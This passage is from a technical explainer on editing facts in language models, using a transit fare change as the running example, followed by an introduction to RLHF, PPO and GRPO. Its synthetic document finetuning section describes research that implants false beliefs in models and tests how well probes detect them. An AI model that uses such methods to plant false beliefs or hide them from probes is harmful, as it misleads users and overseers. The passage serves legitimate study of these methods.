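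Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide but argue that other ways of locating facts are useful. Tracing measures a state's effect on the final output, so it can pick out parts that only format an answer the model has already looked up. To locate the lookup itself for facts about which sport an athlete plays, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

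When they edited facts about 16 or 64 athletes and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, lookup edits beat edits made elsewhere by more than 40 percentage points. They then retrained each edited model on the original answers for half of the athletes. This restored up to 63% of the old answers for the other half when the edits had been placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20% for lookup edits. The advantage of lookup edits mostly disappeared when they changed the sport of every athlete in a category. They also made the edits by fine-tuning, not with ROME's formula, and found the lookup layers by hand.

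The two studies measure success differently. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether the model gives the new answer, which edits at many layers can achieve. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer is gone. For a bus fare, giving the new answer matters most, but someone removing private information from a model would care more about erasing the old one.

Later work has found further problems with tracing single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that rewording a prompt moved the traced layer for the Eiffel Tower's location from 16 to 12 or 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing scores closely matched the best layers for editing in one such model (a correlation of 0.98) but not in another (0.33).

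A single layer chosen for the whole model works better than one chosen by tracing. Datta and colleagues edited each test fact at every layer in turn, then compared the best single layer for the whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. On a question-answering test with Llama 2 7B, the single layer scored 96.7% and the per-fact layers scored 96.9%. The gap was wider for GPT-2 XL on a set of biographies, where the single layer scored 82.6% and the per-fact layers scored 89.0%. The layer chosen by tracing scored only 68.9% there.

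Trying every layer is slow, so they also propose computing the gradient of the loss at each layer for the old answer and for the new one, over a sample of edits, and choosing the layer where the dot product of the two gradients is largest. This is 30 to 60 times faster and usually selects a better layer than tracing does. The improvement over tracing is often small, about 2% in the overall score on GPT-2 XL, and tracing is still better than choosing a layer at random.

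So tracing remains useful as a rough guide to a model. It correctly pointed to the last token of the subject and to the early and middle feed-forward layers. Researchers still use it to choose a range of layers, as *Moir* (2026) does with six consecutive ones. *Moir* also found that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14, so the agency should choose the layers on the version it will deploy. It can do that with trial edits on a sample of its own facts, though a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

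### Trained editors, added memory and prompts

MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2021, makes edits with small additional networks instead of a formula for the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on "An adult single costs $3.00" would compute a gradient and use it to update the weights, which tends to change other answers too. MEND's networks learn from many example edits to turn that gradient into a better-targeted change. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of a column and a row, so the networks can work on these two short lists of numbers instead of the full matrix. Once trained, MEND makes an edit quickly, but the agency would first have to train it on edits similar to its own.

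GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a list of exceptions to one layer. Each entry holds the internal state that the edited question produced, a replacement output and a radius. If a new question produces a state within that radius of the stored one, the layer returns the replacement; otherwise it works as before. Deleting the entry undoes the edit. The radius sets the edit's scope. With a small radius, "How much is an adult single?" triggers the edit but "What do I pay for one adult ride?" does not. WISE keeps edits in a second set of weights and routes each question to the original or the edited set.

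The third alternative is to put the new fact in the prompt. In-context knowledge editing (IKE) adds the fact along with worked examples of how to use it. One example might answer a reworded question about the fare, and another might show that the child fare hasn't changed. This works even with closed models because it needs no access to the weights. It closely resembles retrieval, and the new fact lasts only as long as the software keeps adding it to the prompt.

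### What the methods of 2026 change

MEMIT is still a standard starting point, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent the locate-then-edit family. Several newer methods focus on the scope of an edit and on facts that don't fit the subject-relation-object form.

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, divide an edit into a write, the change that produces the new answer, and an address, which determines when that change applies. In ROME the row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ acts as an address, but it comes from a formula, and nothing trains it to tell a reworded question from a related one. ALOE trains the address. For each fact it adds two vectors to one feed-forward layer, so that an input h produces

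output = Wh + u × g(h)

where u is the write and g(h) is a gate between 0 and 1. The training examples include rewordings, for which the gate should open, and questions about the same subject with a different relation, for which it should stay shut. An edit to the price of an adult single would then leave the answer about how long the ticket is valid unchanged, which is hard for a method whose key depends only on the subject.

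The gate also makes failures easier to diagnose. If it stays shut, the address is too narrow, and if it opens but the answer is wrong, the problem is in the write. After 839 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the gates opened to 0.860 on average for the original requests but only to 0.057 for reworded ones. ALOE therefore keeps edits from spreading to other questions, but it also fails to apply them to many questions they should cover.

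Rules are harder to edit than single facts. The agency's rule that children pay half the adult fare could appear as a sentence, a formula or a worked case. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different forms of a rule depend on different layers, so it updates groups of layers separately. For models that also take images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes a new choice of layers for each input. This scored 76.3% on the paper's stricter generalisation test, versus 75.0% for layers chosen by tracing, but did slightly worse on the ordinary test.

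Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, train a model once to use edited facts, then supply the facts when it is asked a question. Their method, CoT2Edit, starts with supervised training on worked reasoning from about 3,000 edits, some given as short facts and others as passages of text. It then applies reinforcement learning on about 10,000 further generated examples, rewarding correct answers in the right format. When a question arrives, a search finds the closest edited fact, and the model reasons from it. If a rider asks what two adult singles cost, the search should return the $3.00 fare, and the model can work out $6.00.

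## Testing edits against retrieval and further training

After editing the fare, the agency must check whether the assistant quotes the new price, uses it correctly in other answers and answers everything else as before. It should also compare the edit with two alternatives: putting the fare in the prompt, or training the model further on documents that state it. How it runs these tests matters, because the same edit can score above 95% in one test and below 60% in another.

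### Reliability, generalization, locality and portability

Researchers usually judge edits on four measures. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines each as the share of correct answers on a different set of questions.

| Measure | Questions | Example for the fare edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited question itself | How much is an adult single? | $3.00 |
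| Generalization | Rewordings of it | What do I pay for one adult ride? | $3.00 |
| Locality | Questions the edit should not affect | How long is an adult single valid? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | Questions whose answers depend on the new fact | A monthly pass costs $90. After how many single rides does it pay off? | 30 |

A model that answered "$3.00" to everything would score 100% on both reliability and generalization, so those two measures mean little without the others.

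The pass question tests whether the model can use the new fare. The $90 pass broke even at 90 / 2.50 = 36 rides a month under the old fare, and it breaks even at 90 / 3.00 = 30 under the new one. A rider who makes 32 trips a month would now spend $96 on single tickets, so the pass saves $6. An assistant that quotes the $3.00 fare but still gives 36 as the break-even point would advise this rider against the pass.

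### Which other answers should change

The question about the pass has a clear answer only because it includes the pass's price. Transit agencies often raise several prices together, and the edit contains no information about the other prices.

Suppose the model's weights hold three facts: an adult single costs $2.50, a child pays half the adult fare, and a child single costs $1.25. If the adult fare rises to $3.00, the other two facts can't both be true. Either the child fare has risen to $1.50 or the half-fare rule has ended, and we can't tell which by logic alone.

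Philosophers call this the problem of belief revision. In *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that model editing faces the same problem, and that nobody has a general solution. Many links between facts are also only probable. A higher adult fare makes a higher pass price more likely, but doesn't guarantee it. To get definite correct answers, Hase and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset in which an ideal reasoner, following the rules of probability, calculates how much each related belief should change.

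The problem is worse for invented facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to state that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It is unclear whether the length of a year should change too, or whether some other mechanism preserves it. The agency, by contrast, sets the fares and can look up the answer. Before editing, it should list the related facts that changed and those that didn't, and test both groups.

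### Why the usual tests give high scores

Papers on editing methods often report success rates close to 100%. To test these methods on ordinary question answering, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public collections. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the model to give the correct answer, one question at a time, and asked again. On Llama 2 7B, six methods averaged a 38.5% success rate, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

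Harder questions explain little of this gap. When Yang and colleagues applied their realistic test to two older benchmarks, average reliability across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

They then changed the test conditions separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the questions. The table arranges their results so that each row adds one change to the row above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

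| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A judge model marks the whole answer right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

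GRACE loses most of its score when instructions precede the question, evidently because a few extra words can move the model's internal state outside the radius of the stored edit.

The third row removes teacher forcing. With teacher forcing, the software gives the model the correct answer so far, as in training, and checks only whether it predicts the next token. Suppose the new answer is "three dollars" and the edited model starts with "two". The software marks that token wrong but replaces it with "three". The model then predicts "dollars" and scores 50%, although a rider would have read "two dollars".

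For every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes from letting the model finish its answer. The usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, so it misses any errors that follow. One edited model correctly named the first physics Nobel laureate, then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The same test would count "$3.00, or $2.50 if you pay cash" as correct even if the agency had no cash fare.

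The size of these drops depends on the order of the changes. Without task instructions, FT-M's score fell from 100% to 20.2% when the model generated each answer until it stopped on its own. Instructions apparently help a model stop, so the agency should test with the exact prompt it will use in service.

### Measuring what stayed the same

Locality tests have a different flaw. They are meant to show whether an edit changed the model's other answers, but most compare the edited model's answers with correct answers rather than with the original model's answers. If the model gave the same wrong time for the last train before and after an unrelated edit, the test records a failure even though the edit did no harm.

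Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how often this happens. They gave 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE to Llama 3 8B before any edit, and only about 33% of its answers agreed with the answer list. The strictest test accepted just 0.5% of those, because it required the exact wording and rejected, for example, "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

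Scoring by token with teacher forcing has the opposite problem of overstating accuracy. Once the software has supplied "Massachusetts", the model can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing where the person works. On questions the model answered incorrectly, this method still gave it a score of 37.6%.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with its earlier self. At the end of each question, they take the k tokens that the model considers most likely to come next, before and after the edit, and compute

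overlap = (tokens in both lists) / k

If four of the five most likely tokens are the same, the overlap is 80%. Another measure is the KL divergence between the full probability distributions.

To compare the old and new measures, they made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT and varied λ, which controls how strongly MEMIT preserves old associations, by a factor of 10,000. On questions from CounterFact, a standard locality score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, but the share of questions whose most likely next token stayed the same fell from 95.4% to 74.1% as preservation weakened. Someone relying on the standard score could therefore mistake an aggressive edit for a harmless one.

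The new measure also shows a larger gap between methods. AlphaEdit scored 87.2% on the standard test and MEMIT 87.7%, but AlphaEdit left the most likely token unchanged on 71.2% of the questions, compared with 76.8% for MEMIT. On ZsRE, the figures were 32.6% and 46.0%. AlphaEdit's restriction to unused directions evidently protects less than its design suggests.

The overlap is also limited because it covers only the first token of the answer. It would register a harmless switch from "The" to "It", but could miss a change in the child fare from $1.25 to $1.50, since both start with a dollar sign. The agency should also compare complete answers.

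### From one edit to a thousand

Fares, routes and stops keep changing, so the agency would need to edit the same model repeatedly. Ren and colleagues tested ten editing methods and a retrieval baseline on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though not every method on every model. The models answered in free text, and a larger model judged the answers. People who checked 250 of these judgments agreed with 96% of them.

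The next table gives reliability on Llama 3.1 8B after successive edits from ZsRE.

| Edits so far | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 79% | 80% | 18% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% | 73% | 0% |
| 20 | 83% | 73% | 43% | 0% |
| 50 | 83% | 75% | 2% | 0% |
| 500 | 80% | 71% | 2% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MEMIT's failure is particularly dangerous because it is sudden. An agency that tested it after 500 edits would have had little warning that it would fail by 1,000.

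Yang and colleagues found a similar collapse on QAEdit. After 1,000 successive edits, the methods averaged about 9% reliability across three models. Without FT-M, which reached 40.5%, the average was about 3%. But FT-M also damaged other answers, and on Llama 3 8B its locality fell to 0.4%.

Grouping the edits helped MEMIT, which did best when it made all 1,000 together. But neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on Llama 3 8B with any grouping. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five groups of 20, later groups undid earlier edits and were themselves less successful. If the agency uses MEMIT, it should therefore apply all current changes to the original model in one batch each time.

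AlphaEdit lasted longest in Ren and colleagues' tests, but its reliability varied with the model and settings. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, reliability fell to almost zero over the full sequence of edits. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising one regularisation setting from 1 to 10 increased reliability from 37.2% to 66.7%.

### SCR, the retrieval baseline

The baseline in these tests was Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a retrieval method that He, Song and Sun introduced in 2025. It stores each new fact as text and filters the search results before adding them to the prompt.

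After the full set of more than 1,000 ZsRE edits, the results on Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The biggest difference is in portability. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model could state most of the new facts but could rarely use them, so an assistant edited this way could quote $3.00 and still get the monthly pass wrong. SCR did much better but still failed more than half of the portability questions.

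The locality column uses a list of correct answers, so it has the flaw that Liu and colleagues describe. AlphaEdit's score of 8.4% is less alarming given that the unedited model scored only 14.3%. In a separate check, Ren and colleagues compared each model's output with its output before the edits. AlphaEdit left 1.3% of the answers exactly the same, SCR 46.0%, and GRACE 100%. This test is strict, since any rewording counts as a change, but it shows that retrieval, too, can alter answers to unrelated questions.

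SCR also had advantages in the test that it might not have in real use. Its memory held only the new facts, while the agency's collection would include old notices, duplicate pages and fares for other services. Even without that extra material, reliability fell from 95% with 100 stored facts to 86% with 1,000 when the search returned three results. SCR's three creators also co-wrote Ren and colleagues' paper, which has five authors. The paper's results still agree with other groups' results on the main point, that most editing methods fail after many successive edits.

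Using both methods together didn't help much. With all the ZsRE edits, it lowered portability from 46.4% for SCR alone to 26.8% for SCR on a model already edited with AlphaEdit. The edits seem to have made the model worse at using the retrieved text, so editing the fare and also retrieving it may not give the agency two layers of protection.

Ren and colleagues also tested news events, which each contain several facts. For example, a fare reform might raise the adult single fare, abolish a zone and introduce a family ticket. They had GPT-4o split each event into separate facts for the editing methods, while SCR kept the original text. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit answered 14.2% of the questions about the events correctly after successive edits, and SCR answered 53.0%.

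### When the model reasons before it answers

Edits can also fail in models trained to write out their reasoning. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model of this kind, and found that it could start with the new answer and then abandon it while reasoning. In one test, they edited the model to say that the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, was Dagobert. The model began with "Dagobert?", continued "Wait, no", and settled on Clovis I, a Frankish king who was neither the old answer nor the new one. An edited bus fare could be lost in the same way if the model starts with $3.00 and then considers other things it associates with bus tickets.

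After successive ZsRE edits, AlphaEdit's reliability on this model was 46%, against 90% for SCR. But AlphaEdit barely changed the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks, which was 53.5% before editing and 53.1% after 100 edits. ROME lowered the average to 50.7% after ten edits and to zero after 100. AlphaEdit's results show that a model can keep its general ability when many edits fail, so a good benchmark score after editing isn't evidence that the edits worked.

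### Editing time and answering time

The main practical argument for editing is faster answers. AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit, after which Llama 3.1 8B answered in 0.83 seconds. SCR took almost no time to store a fact, but with 100 facts in memory, each answer took 1.67 seconds.

Each answer from the edited model therefore saves about 0.84 seconds. A single edit takes 14 seconds, so it saves time overall after 17 questions, and 100 edits do so after about 1,700. A busy assistant would answer that many within a day, so editing time is rarely a reason to avoid editing and matters less than the quality of the answers.

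### The collapse hypothesis

Ren and colleagues also suggest why small edits can do wide damage. Across ordinary text, a model's internal states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, a pattern the researchers call dimensional collapse. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they measured, the strongest direction had a scale at least four million times that of the weakest.

Let σₖ be the singular value of direction k, a measure of how much n sampled states vary along it. The typical size of a state in that direction is σₖ / √n. If an edit shifts the state by cₖ, the relative change is

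Rₖ = √n × |cₖ| / σₖ

Suppose a state usually has a size of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an edit shifts both by 0.1. That shift is 1% of the usual size in the first direction but 10 times the usual size in the second, so later layers receive a state unlike any that occurred in training.

The argument makes three assumptions:

- The states really are this uneven.
- A single edit changes them little enough for a linear approximation to hold.
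- The main directions stay the same over a short run of edits.

If successive edits also push in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to their number. Ren and colleagues found that the weak directions shift quickly under repeated editing, which violates the third assumption, and they argue that the real damage may therefore be worse than the formula predicts.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Reliability fell as distortion grew for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but not clearly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Distortion and failure both increase with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. A large relative change also isn't enough to break a model. After one edit by AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME, Rₖ was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in the measured layers of Llama 3.1 8B, yet the model still answered questions.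 Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis that others could refute, and they don't rule out better forms of editing.

### WikiBigEdit: half a million updates

A thousand edits is still few compared with how much the world changes between two releases of a model. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, WikiBigEdit, built from changes to the public database Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight rounds. Before any updates, the five models tested got about 82% of the questions wrong.

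They compared editing with retrieval and with continued fine-tuning through a small LoRA adapter. One version of the fine-tuning used merging, which blends the adapter's weights with earlier ones after each round.

| Approach | What happened as updates accumulated |
|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | Accuracy on Llama 2 7B collapsed within a few hundred updates |
| WISE | Accuracy fell back to the unedited level within 10,000 updates |
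| LoRA | New facts took hold for about 100,000 updates, then accuracy fell to the original level or below |
| LoRA with merging | Slower at first, but better than plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates |
| Retrieval | Almost perfect on the stored questions; 78.6% on rewordings |

Retrieval scored almost perfectly, but its memory held the same question-answer pairs that the test used, so the software only had to find an identical question. Reworded questions are a better test. When another model rewrote the questions in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective, accuracy fell to 66.2%. Retrieval at most doubled the time per answer.

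Retrieval did poorly on questions that combine two updates. For example, the database records that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, and a test question might ask which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. The search has little to match because the question doesn't mention the iPod. It found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

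The agency could run into this with the monthly pass. A rider who asks "Is the pass worth it for me?" doesn't mention the adult single fare, so the search may return only the page about passes. One remedy is to put the single fare and the break-even point on that page too.

Among the methods that add nothing to the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat the specialised editors at this scale. However, the adapters that worked had a rank of only 4, and larger ones were unstable. Thede and colleagues also trained on short question-answer pairs, which give a model little practice in using a fact.

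### Synthetic document finetuning

Another way to train a fact into the weights is to surround it with the kind of text in which a model would normally meet it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) does this with thousands of generated documents. Slocum and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with its background and consequences. The agency's would give the new fare, the date of the change, the reason for it, and the prices that stayed the same.
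2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the fact, such as news reports, council minutes and leaflets, then propose specific documents of each type.
3. Have it write each document in full, criticise the draft and revise it.
4. Put a short tag at the start of every document and leave the tag out of the loss. Mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
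5. Train an instruction-tuned model on the mixture with the pretraining loss. Slocum and colleagues used a LoRA adapter, 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

The variety of the documents matters. Training on paraphrases of the description alone taught the model to use the fact less widely.

Slocum and colleagues then tested how thoroughly a model adopts such facts. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news items, and others contradicted basic science. They compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 system prompts, standing instructions placed before the user's question.

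One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether models would use this fact without being asked about it directly, the researchers had them write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Models trained with SDF usually used the false temperature, as did prompted models. Models edited with AlphaEdit rarely did.

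**Challenge.** Researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models given the false fact in a prompt often abandoned it. Models trained with SDF mostly kept to it, except where it was absurd. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Letting Qwen3 32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently restore the true facts.

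**Probing.** Linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones classified most facts implanted by SDF as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to detect implanted falsehoods, detected most of them, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

These results are encouraging for the fare edit, since a price rise after the cutoff is plausible and contradicts little else. The challenge test is also directly relevant, because a rider may insist that a single costs $2.50 and the assistant should still answer $3.00.

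The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it writes single facts. The researchers had to break each description into one-sentence edits, and the edited model often repeated one part of the story without the rest. The scores also leave out ambiguous answers, and the three groups of tests measure how well the model adopts a fact, not what other knowledge the training damages. Training also takes a lot of text. At 500 tokens per document, 40,000 documents come to 20 million tokens for one fact. That might be reasonable for a new line with stations, connections and rules that riders will ask about for years, but hardly for a fare that may change again next spring.

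### When an edit is the better choice

Editing is most useful when only a few facts have changed and the prompt has no room for them. For example, a ticket machine might run a small model offline with a tight limit on prompt length. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, single ROME edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded on 69.1% of QAEdit questions and 87.7% of CounterFact questions. AlphaEdit stayed about 83% reliable through the first 50 edits on Llama 3.1 8B.

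An edit also adds no tokens to the prompt. If retrieval adds 300 tokens per question, a million questions need 300 million extra tokens. For a single fare, though, the agency can simply add the sentence "An adult single costs $3.00" to its standing instructions, which lengthens each prompt by perhaps ten tokens. An edit is worth making only if it works better than adding that sentence.

Even after a single AlphaEdit change to Llama 3.1 8B, portability remains the weak point, at only about 10%. If the ticket machine has to advise riders about passes, the agency would need to edit the break-even figure as a separate fact or have ordinary software calculate it.

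None of these studies edited a model larger than 70 billion parameters, and most of the models date from 2023 to 2025. Newer models may make better use of text in the prompt, so the agency should run the comparison on the model it plans to deploy.

### A test protocol for edits

1. **Decide what should change.** List the edited fact, its consequences and the related facts that stay the same. For the fare, the list would include the child fare, the pass price, the break-even point and how long a ticket is valid. Where a consequence depends on another price, state that price in the test question.
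2. **Write the questions before making the edit.** Use at least 20 rewordings of the edited question, some from real riders, and 20 questions that depend on the new fact. Add 200 locality questions, half of them about closely related facts and half about other subjects. Keep all of them separate from any examples used to make the edit.
3. **Record the original model's answers.** Run every question several times, so that ordinary random variation doesn't later look like damage. Save the probabilities of the next token if the software allows it.
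4. **Test under service conditions.** Use the same instructions, chat format and sampling settings that riders will get. Let the model write its own answer and stop by itself, and never supply part of the correct answer.
5. **Judge the whole answer.** An answer that gives $3.00 and then contradicts itself is wrong. If a judge model does the marking, have staff check a sample of its verdicts.
6. **Compare locality before and after.** Check whether the meaning of each answer changed, whether or not the original was correct. If none of the 200 answers changes, the true rate of change on similar questions is probably below 1.5%. Use the overlap of likely tokens or the KL divergence to catch smaller shifts.
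7. **Challenge the new fact.** Have a simulated rider insist on $2.50, and repeat the test with reasoning turned on if the model has that option. Include cases in which the rider correctly says $3.00.
8. **Check general abilities.** Repeat the agency's route questions, a test of instruction following and some arithmetic.
9. **Repeat the tests as edits accumulate.** Test after 1, 10, 50 and 100 edits, and then after each new batch. Include every earlier edit each time, and stop at the largest number the agency has tested.
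10. **Run the alternatives on the same questions.** Try the unedited model with the new fare in its standing instructions, then with retrieval from the agency's real collection of pages. If the fact will last for years, try further training too. Record the accuracy, the time per answer and the number of tokens for each.

The agency should set its pass marks before it sees the results, and make them strictest for questions where a mistake costs riders money. If the edit does no better than a sentence added to the prompt, the agency should use the sentence, because staff can correct it in a minute when the fare next changes.

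## RLHF: training a reward model and optimising against it

A new fact corrects the fare but won't help with the disputed fine. For the fine, the agency needs to make the model favour one of the answers it already gives over another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can do this by learning a score from people's choices between answers and training the model to give answers that score higher.

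### Collecting comparisons

The agency should first write down what makes an answer better, because raters will otherwise apply their own standards. For the fine, its guide might put agreement with the account record above politeness, and politeness above brevity. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's contractors prioritised helpfulness when comparing answers to train InstructGPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the model was trained and tested by somewhat different standards.

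Next, the agency samples several responses to each prompt, normally from the instruction-tuned model it wants to improve, so that the comparisons cover mistakes this model makes. If every sampled reply wrongly confirms the cancellation, raters have no good reply to choose, so staff should write one by hand.

Raters then pick the better response or rank several. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

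### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward-model loss

A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by modelling a rater who perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward seems higher. The formula holds if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape.

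The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

To fit the reward model, training minimises

loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

averaged over the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives "Your account still shows the fine as unpaid" a score of 0.2 and "You're right, we cancelled it" a score of 0.7. The preferred response is behind by 0.5, so the model gives it a 38% chance of winning and the loss is 0.97. If training moves it ahead by 1, the loss falls to 0.31.

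Disagreement among raters limits how accurate the reward model can be. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy. Such a model predicts a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would, but it is still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

The language model could now train to maximise the reward alone, but the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

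objective = average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen reference model, and β sets the price of each unit of divergence. The average covers responses that π itself generates. Zeng and colleagues give the distribution that maximises this objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

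Suppose the assistant has only two possible replies to the rider. The reference model gives the false reassurance a probability of 0.8 and the truthful reply 0.2. The false reassurance has a reward of 0 and the truthful reply has a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the numerators are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.478. Dividing each by their sum, 2.278, gives probabilities of about 0.35 for the false reassurance and 0.65 for the truthful reply.

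| β | Probability of the truthful reply | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

With β = 0.5, a policy that always gives the truthful reply earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.5 × ln 5 ≈ 0.80. Its objective is therefore just under 0.2, slightly worse than without training and below the optimum of 0.41.

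Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so the agency can't copy β from a project whose reward model uses a different scale. Under the formula, a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward, which is why the agency sampled the model before choosing a method.

### PPO

Real models have far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z. Developers therefore approach the optimum by trial and error, most famously with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model that chooses what to do, here the language model. PPO repeats four steps:

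1. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A separate value model estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage, A, measures how much better or worse things turned out than it expected.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

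PPO limits how far each round can move the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage gains nothing from rising above 0.36. The model then writes new responses and the cycle starts again.

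### GRPO

PPO needs four networks: the language model, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four replies about the fine score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.61, so their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. In the basic version, every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a false sentence in an otherwise good reply as much as the rest of it.

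If every reply in the group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose the reward is 1 for a truthful reply and 0 for a false one. About 94% of groups of eight contain both kinds of reply when the model's replies are truthful 30% of the time, but fewer than 8% do when they are truthful 1% of the time.

### InstructGPT

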